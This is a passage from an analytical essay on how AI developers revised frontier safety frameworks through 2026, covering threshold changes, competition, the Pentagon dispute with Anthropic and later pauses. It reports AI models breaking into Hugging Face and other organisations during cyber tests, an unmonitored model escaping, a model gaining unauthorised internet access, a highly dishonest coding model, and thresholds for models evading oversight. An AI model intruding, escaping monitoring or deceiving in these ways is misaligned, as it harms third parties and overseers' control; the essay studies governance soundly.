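Removing "can" may matter more than removing the number. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it was able to double the pace of research, even if nobody had used it to do so. Under version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, when safeguards should already be in place. Google DeepMind partly makes up for this with "alert thresholds", which should give the company warning before a model reaches the actual threshold.

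Version 3.0 also made marginal risk a factor in release decisions. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk already posed by other available models. When Google DeepMind assesses a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it may now consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If so, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Zhu found no such provision in version 2.0.

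Google DeepMind's clause follows the same logic as OpenAI's competitor clause but lacks its conditions. Google DeepMind does not promise to confirm the facts rigorously, to announce that a competitor's model affected its decision, or to stay more protective than that competitor. It treats the comparison as one factor among several, so readers may never learn how much weight it carried. For models that accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind does not list other companies' models as a factor in deployment decisions, but it may still justify its security measures by pointing to those that other companies apply.

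Version 3.0 also made it harder to see who is responsible. Before a release, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. Version 2.0 named three councils as reviewers, while version 3.0 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The company can now change who approves a release without changing the framework, and outsiders cannot tell from the framework which body should review the safety case. Google DeepMind previously said that red-teaming would lead to updates of the safety case, but now says it may update the case if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

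*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework as an expansion of the risks it covers, which was partly accurate. The new version includes an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The two companies had much the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about whether a policy on severe harm should cover manipulation.

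### The 2026 revision at Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for dangers that are significant but not yet severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. Version 3.0 described that ability in almost the same words, but in a section that was "illustrative only". Google DeepMind now promises periodic risk assessments once a model reaches this level, including assessments of high-risk use inside the company.

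Google DeepMind also raised the security it recommends for models that people could misuse, from Security Level 2 to a new "2+". The higher level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for example through dedicated teams for insider risk and background checks on staff with sensitive access. Anthropic had narrowed its standard on insiders eleven months earlier. Google DeepMind may still accept less security than it recommends, for instance if it matches the security of comparable models elsewhere.

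Version 3.1 made the rules for accepting risk firmer by deleting the words "for example". Version 3.0 deemed a dangerous model acceptable "if, for example," it met certain conditions, which left room to accept one on other, unwritten grounds.

Some edits in version 3.1 loosened Google DeepMind's framework. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment for a later version of a model if it was meaningfully more capable. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google DeepMind also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company replaced its promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it, which is a small loss, since an unneeded update has no benefit. It also removed a higher level of misalignment risk, at which monitoring a model's written reasoning would no longer be enough. Version 3.0 had offered only future research in response to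 that level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of the update, calls it an improvement overall but describes the new governance section as "thin". That description is too mild, because the section is one paragraph and names no body or person. It therefore does not restore the councils in version 2.0.

### Meta

Meta replaced version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework with version 2 on 7 April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In version 1.1, the rule for a model at the "high" risk threshold, meaning one that would significantly help bring about a catastrophe, was "Do not release". Zhu reports that the rule in version 2 is "Deploy with mitigations".

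These labels exaggerate the difference. In version 1.1, Meta also said it would apply safeguards to bring a high-risk model down to "moderate" risk, which presumably opened a way to release it. Version 2 makes this route explicit, and Meta will not deploy the model externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand attack well enough to keep the risk moderate or lower. Zhu codes the change as a weakening that also contains a strengthening, which seems right because Meta now demands more evidence but no longer forbids the release of a high-risk model by default.

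Most of the other changes are additions. Meta weakened, removed or relocated 11 existing commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57, more than any other revision in Zhu's collection. Zhu counts present-tense descriptions of practices as commitments, so a developer that describes its procedures in more detail will appear to promise much more, and Meta's version 2 runs to at least 44 pages. The count also gives a new reporting step the same weight as a ban on release. Still, Meta's record here is better than OpenAI's, because it loosened slightly fewer existing commitments than it strengthened.

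### xAI

xAI has revised its framework four times since its first draft of February 2025. The first revision came ten days later and made one material change. The next, in August 2025, weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the latest, dated 30 June 2026, xAI loosened 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten.

xAI's June revision replaced the requirement that a model be dishonest in less than half of cases on the MASK benchmark. xAI had planned to supplement that requirement with thresholds on other benchmarks. It now applies acceptance criteria to each risk it has identified, "incorporating a margin of security". The new rule is broader on paper because it covers risks other than dishonesty. But under the old one, anyone able to run the benchmark could have shown that xAI should not deploy a model that lied in 55% of cases.

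### Did the old rules deserve to go?

Developers wrote many of these rules before they had any experience applying them, and the best argument for the revisions is that some rules did not work. OpenAI had good reason to stop relying on repeated tests of a model that had learned to refuse. It also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in its work. Exempting compressed copies of a harmless model gives testers more time for models that might be dangerous. Meta's flat ban would have been hard to defend if the company could show that its safeguards held up under attack.

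This defence works best where the developer replaced a bad rule with a better one. xAI could have replaced its lax honesty figure with a stricter one. Two competitors have published figures for the pace of AI progress, which weakens any argument by Google DeepMind that nobody knows how to measure it. Anthropic included a rough doubling in its own definition in July 2026, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress at five times the pace of 2024. The defence is weaker for the provisions on competitors, because they prepare for a situation in which keeping the rule would put the developer at a disadvantage and do not repair a rule that had failed in use.

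The developers' stated reasons vary a great deal in quality:

| Developer | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | May lower safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones | Weakened | A rival could raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve |
| OpenAI (2025) | Persuasion leaves the framework | Weakened | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
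| OpenAI (2025) | Assessment of each safeguard replaces a maximum risk score | Mixed | The old method was "flawed" |
| OpenAI (2025) | Models derived from one below High are ordinarily exempt from extra measures | Weakened | None in the changelog |
| OpenAI (2025) | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of models at High in cyberattack | Strengthened | Such a model could undermine control of other risks |
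| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI research threshold loses "2x", its dates and the word "can" | Weakened | The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Competitors' models may count in release decisions | Weakened | A release adds little risk if similar models are less protected |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Appropriate governance function" replaces three named councils | Weakened | None in the framework |
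| Google DeepMind (2026) | Lower thresholds for significant risks | Strengthened | Some risks appear below the critical levels |
| Meta (2026) | "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations" | Mixed, mainly weakened | The changelog entry records the change without a reason |
| xAI (2026) | General acceptance criteria replace the honesty figure | Weakened | No published account |

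## How do competition and geopolitics push developers to loosen commitments?

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping most of its promise to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both written provisions that let a competitor's weaker safeguards influence their own. Safeguards take time and money, so a developer that adopts them alone can fall behind. A simple game shows how this pressure works and when companies can resist it. Showing that competition caused a particular change is harder, because several changes have other explanations and the best-documented case of outside pressure, Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, was about a different kind of commitment.

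### A game between two companies

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the pathogen filter, has one equally capable competitor, Brightwater. Each must decide whether to keep a burdensome safeguard, such as a month of testing before every release. The made-up payoffs below, with Larkfield's listed first, measure how well each company does and leave out any harm to the public.

| | Brightwater keeps | Brightwater drops |
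|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Larkfield drops** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Brightwater keeps its safeguard, Larkfield gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If Brightwater drops its safeguard, Larkfield gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. Larkfield therefore does better by dropping its safeguard, whatever it expects Brightwater to do. Brightwater is in the same position, so both drop their safeguards and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the safeguard does not help if a company can break the promise without penalty.

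In this game a company always gains exactly 1 by dropping its promise, so any outside penalty above 1 would make keeping the promise the better choice. The penalty could be a fine, a lost customer or the resignation of staff who joined because of the promise.

Real developers face this choice again with every model, which gives them another reason to keep their safeguards. Suppose each company keeps its safeguard until it discovers that the other has dropped its own, then drops its safeguard permanently. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. A company has a low *d* if it is impatient or expects the race to end soon.

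If Larkfield always keeps its safeguard, its total payoff is 3/(1 − *d*). If it drops the safeguard now and Brightwater notices after *k* rounds, Larkfield gets 4 in each of those *k* rounds and 2 in every later round, for a total of (4 − 2*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the safeguard is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*^*k*, which simplifies to *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2.

If Brightwater notices after one round, Larkfield keeps its safeguard as long as *d* is at least 0.5. If Brightwater needs four rounds to notice, *d* must be at least about 0.84. A company with a *d* of 0.8 would therefore keep its safeguard if its rival needed three rounds to notice, but not if it needed four. If nobody ever noticed, no *d* below 1 would be enough.

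Anthropic made an unlisted change in October 2024, but most press coverage dated it to February 2026, sixteen months later. If competitors had taken as long to notice and each round lasted a month, restraint would have required a *d* of about 0.96, which means valuing a point a year away at roughly 60% of a point today. Most established businesses are more patient than that, but a company that expects the race to end in a year or two might not be. A competitor could have found the change immediately by comparing the old and new texts, whereas a change in practice might stay hidden for much longer.

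Repeating the game makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each company expects the other to drop, both will still drop in every round. Permanent retaliation is also crude. If Brightwater mistook a harmless edit for a weakening, it would end the restraint for good and punish Larkfield by exposing the public to more risk. With five or six companies, Brightwater could not punish one without also hurting the others.

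### Knowing a competitor's abilities and knowing its safeguards

In the repeated game, companies hold back more when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a very different result with a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its choice alone, the danger of a disaster grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Adding teams can also increase the danger, and so can greater enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

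In the model, more information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous overall, and Larkfield's position suggests why. Suppose Larkfield could finish a month earlier by skipping its tests. If it has no idea how far along Brightwater is, that month probably won't decide who wins, but skipping the tests certainly makes a disaster more likely. If Larkfield learns that Brightwater is two weeks ahead, it knows that skipping the tests would win the race. Information can also make a company more cautious, since Larkfield would have time to run every test if it knew that Brightwater was a year behind.

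The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A competitor's capabilities show how close the race is, while its safeguards show whether it is still exercising restraint. A developer that wanted to encourage restraint would therefore report its safeguards quickly and be more careful about revealing what its unreleased models can do. In practice it is hard to separate the two, because to show that it applied the right safeguards, a developer has to say which capability thresholds its model has crossed, and that tells competitors how advanced the model is.

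Information about a company's weak safeguards can do harm by giving competitors a reason to weaken theirs. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, evidence that another company has weak safeguards is one of the conditions for OpenAI to reduce its own. The prospect of discovery may still deter companies from weakening their safeguards in the first place.

### Release dates and investors

Safety frameworks put the most pressure on a company when a model is nearly ready to release, because a test result can then delay it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account is useful because he was writing from inside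 the company, but he was also defending a revision he had led.

The pressure may therefore first affect how a company classifies a model. According to Gallagher, xAI published a 50% limit on dishonesty in August 2025 and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the benchmark used for that limit. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. xAI apparently cared more about releasing the model than about following the plain wording of the rule. But Gallagher does not show that a competitor's launch determined the date, and a company with no competitors might also have wanted to start selling a finished product.

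Investors and suppliers of computing power could add to the pressure. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once those policies became inconvenient. They argued that training runs costing billions of dollars make developers depend on backers who will not accept commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to pursue safety would then have to act like any other business to stay at the frontier.

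The sums involved make this plausible. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $55 million a day. If Anthropic delayed a launch, it could still sell older models, but it could lose customers to competitors. But Gallagher does not name any investor or supplier that demanded a change to a framework. Anthropic's revision fits Hermle and Leicht's prediction, though the company could also have made the change because it found its own rule unworkable.

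### The Pentagon's demand

The US government is also a customer, and in 2026 it tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. These limits were usage restrictions, which govern what a customer may do with a model, whereas a safety framework governs the developer's own conduct. A company can loosen one without loosening the other.

The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had always prohibited the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and,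 in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

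Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

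Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the protections that OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in that view.

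The incentives resembled those in the game, except that a powerful customer rewarded the company that gave way. Anthropic submitted evidence that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut it. But some people at competing companies opposed Anthropic's exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of one of the resulting cases, lists a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Several technology trade associations also supported Anthropic.

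### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two supply chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its authority under a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries.

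Lin's strongest evidence was that, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official whose memorandum had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but could not punish one for criticising it. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she cancelled the designation she was reviewing and made the injunction permanent.

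The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result under the other law, ruling two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

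On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

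If both rulings stand, the government cannot punish a developer for criticism, but the Pentagon can exclude one because of restrictions it might build into a model. This could eventually affect safety frameworks too, since a military customer might also object to a model trained to refuse help with pathogens. In Lin's account of the negotiations, however, the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to change its framework.

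### The argument about authoritarian states

Some opponents of unilateral pauses worry less about a careless company than about an authoritarian state. They argue that if developers in democracies slow down, such a state could take the lead in AI and gain a military advantage. This concern is more serious than a fear of losing customers, and it would justify loosening some commitments if the safeguard caused a real delay and the foreign competitor were close enough for that delay to matter.

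Concern about authoritarian rivals is also a reason to tighten security, because a government that can steal a model's weights does not need to build the model itself. A developer with this concern should therefore make protection against theft by states one of the last commitments it gives up. Yet in February 2026, Anthropic turned its future commitment to such protection into a recommendation for the industry. The company may have had good practical reasons, but concern about authoritarian rivals does not support the change.

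Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI singled out foreign states when explaining their most important concessions to competition. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic was worried about "less responsible actors", and OpenAI's clause refers to any other frontier developer. Fear of authoritarianism can also be a reason to keep restrictions. In a January 2026 essay that Lin's ruling discusses, Amodei called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including in democracies.

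### Which changes did competition cause?

A company's stated reason is some evidence of why it made a change, but it can mislead. Competition is a convenient excuse because it shifts part of the blame to others. But a company cutting costs to keep up may prefer to say the old rule was flawed.

Competition clearly influenced OpenAI's competitor clause and the provision on other companies' models that Google DeepMind added in 2025, since neither company would need such a provision without competitors. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, responded to OpenAI's clause by warning that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He may prove right, but the provisions only permit the companies to lower safeguards and do not show that either has done so.

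Anthropic's version 3.0 is the strongest case, because the company named competition as its reason for giving up an existing promise. But competition is only part of the explanation. A pause would be expensive even for a company with no competitors, which would still have to pay its staff without the income from its next model. Anthropic still recommends many of the same measures to the whole industry, which implies that it would accept the old rule if every developer were bound by it. But Karnofsky also said that the highest level of security was not currently possible, and binding every developer would not change that. Competition probably explains most of the retreat from the pause and less of the retreat on security.

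Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon dispute influenced version 3.0. The dispute may have affected when Anthropic published the policy, which came out on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It is less likely to have affected the contents, because Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, months before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". Hegseth also wanted the company to drop its usage restrictions, which version 3.0 did not do.

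Competition is only a speculative explanation for several other changes. xAI and Google DeepMind did not cite competitors when they changed their thresholds for honesty and AI research. Both companies were under competitive pressure at the time, but they were also under pressure when they tightened other commitments.

Competition probably doesn't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in Goldman and Kahn's article whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". But an anonymous safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told them the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Google DeepMind faced much the same competition and added a threshold for manipulation five months later, which also weakens Etzioni's suggestion. OpenAI's old method of retesting models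 had a technical flaw, so the company may have dropped it for reasons other than competition.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure" rather than safety governs the company's decisions. That explanation does not fit all developers, since Google DeepMind and Meta mostly tightened or added commitments in April 2026 even though they still faced competition.

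In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raised a different worry, that companies would downgrade particular risks just as their models began to approach them. A threshold places little burden on a developer while every model is far below it, so the developer may first reconsider it when it is about to become burdensome. Anthropic's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work fits this pattern, since the company removed it just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. A company's own progress, as well as a competitor's, could make such a threshold harder to keep.

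## Why did some developers tighten their practice in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, while still competing closely with each other. OpenAI acted mainly because its models had attacked another company in July and because a rule in its safety framework applied to its next model. Anthropic's largest step, a delay of at least six weeks announced in November, has no single obvious cause. Most of these steps did not change the companies' frameworks, so either company could reverse those steps without revising its framework.

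### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

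OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it was satisfied with the security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

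The pauses got most of the attention, but the new monitoring may be a greater burden on OpenAI. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring will require extra computing power on every run for as long as OpenAI keeps the practice.

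OpenAI also slowed development of Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development because version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required it.

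This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written commitment slowing a developer down, and OpenAI applied the rule before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the company also decided what the rule required. It let some work on Astra continue under its strictest security controls, and outsiders cannot check whether those controls already met the framework's standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, 25 days after the company's first warning, confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

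By contrast, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had halted the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

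Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* describes the release as scrapped, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) does not rule out a later release. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

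### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

In May 2026 OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August it wanted an approach that "extends beyond" the framework, and promised to "evolve" the document to cover training as well as deployment. On 14 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the reason that older frameworks, including Anthropic's, focused mainly on releasing finished models and not on what happens while a company builds them (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

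Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that two weeks later the company described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". An aspiration is considerably weaker than a requirement to finish a safety case before each such run.

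As of early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework. When it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November, it rated the model "Critical", the term it already used in version 2 (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

OpenAI's blog post of 18 November partly fills the gap. OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to move from there to public release. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how a model will behave. It says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions. If OpenAI skipped such a review, an employee could cite the blog post, but the omission probably wouldn't violate the framework.

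### Anthropic's pauses and two essays

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and, in August, paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* confirms both steps, citing the filing Anthropic made before its stock market listing.

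On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing too quickly for its developers to stay fully in control, partly because AI was contributing to its own development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto summarises the proposal as three stages. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then developers in democracies would coordinate, and finally governments, including China's, would coordinate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first stage.

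In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced steps that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and protection against theft of the model's weights. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, also reports that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

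A six-week delay is significant because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will probably lose less than that because it is continuing smaller-scale work, which will recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile.

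Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic trained such a model every 120 days, 14 days would cover about 12% of each cycle, while Amodei's proposal would cover 50% to 75%. Security, alignment and safety research are exempt once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use. Many techniques serve both safety and capability, so the amount of research delayed depends largely on how Anthropic classifies its own projects.

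Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models if it has a significant lead, but Amodei's estimate of the gaps between companies suggests that it doesn't have one. For six weeks, Anthropic therefore voluntarily did something close to what it had declined to promise in February.

Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would discover this. The new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 version of the policy tied a pause to test results and missing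 safeguards.

### How easily could the companies reverse these steps?

A one-off decision ends when the company says so. A stated practice is meant to continue, but it appears only in a post, essay or interview. A framework commitment is harder to drop quietly, because the company has to break it or revise a document that others watch. Only the slowdown of Astra was clearly based on a framework commitment.

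| Step | Status | What would let the company reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra (August) | Framework commitment | Judging the safeguards sufficient, as it did on 1 September, or revising the framework |
| OpenAI pauses training (two weeks in summer, eleven days from September) | One-off decisions | Nothing further; both pauses have ended |
| OpenAI monitors training runs that use tools (since August) | Stated practice | An internal decision to monitor fewer runs |
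| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | One-off decision | Deciding that the model, or a retrained version, meets its standards |
| OpenAI writes safety cases and reviews models at each stage (September to November) | Stated practice | An internal decision, until a framework includes them |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | One-off decision | Deciding that the environments are safe enough |
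| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | One-off decision | Declaring itself satisfied in January |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in capability research (November) | Stated practice, described as an experiment | Ending the experiment, or classifying more research as safety work |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to safety work (November) | One-off decision | Moving them back |

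Still, some of these steps would be hard to undo. OpenAI has rebuilt much of its research infrastructure around stronger isolation and would gain little by removing that isolation. It could switch off monitoring much more easily, and that would free up the computing power monitoring uses.

### Incidents as a cause

OpenAI's response is consistent with the incidents having caused the tightening, because it came soon after them and addressed what had failed. The company restricted its research systems immediately after it learned of the Hugging Face attack, and it extended monitoring to the kind of work it had left unmonitored. It paused training again after the September incident. Anthropic likewise suspended the kind of evaluation in which its own models had gone wrong.

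The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* paraphrases OpenAI as saying that its new measures were "not solely" a response to the Hugging Face incident. The slowdown of Astra supports this, since OpenAI's tests of that model would have triggered the framework's rule even without the incident. But OpenAI might have interpreted the rule less strictly if it had not been dealing with a public failure at the same time.

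The incidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, and one of its main purposes was to prevent the theft of model weights, which was not the problem at Hugging Face. He argued more broadly that AI was speeding up its own development. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic had decided on a delay before METR published that estimate on 5 November.

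### Expected regulation

A company that expects a law might adopt its requirements early, or tighten its practice in the hope of avoiding a stricter one. Anthropic saw stricter regulation as a risk. It told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

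But a binding federal slowdown did not look close. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and the accord that the leading companies signed with him later that month was voluntary. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation. The companies seem to have been trying more to shape future rules than to prepare for particular ones.

Anthropic's own lobbying complicates this, because the draft bill it was promoting in Washington in October was much weaker than what Amodei proposed publicly in November. In the November essay, he called for regulators with the power to block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable, and said federal law should mostly leave states free to go further. The draft bill, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion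 in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic official soon said the company would change that language.

### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The rise is not clear evidence that the delay was good publicity. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise very sceptical of the company, notes that MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

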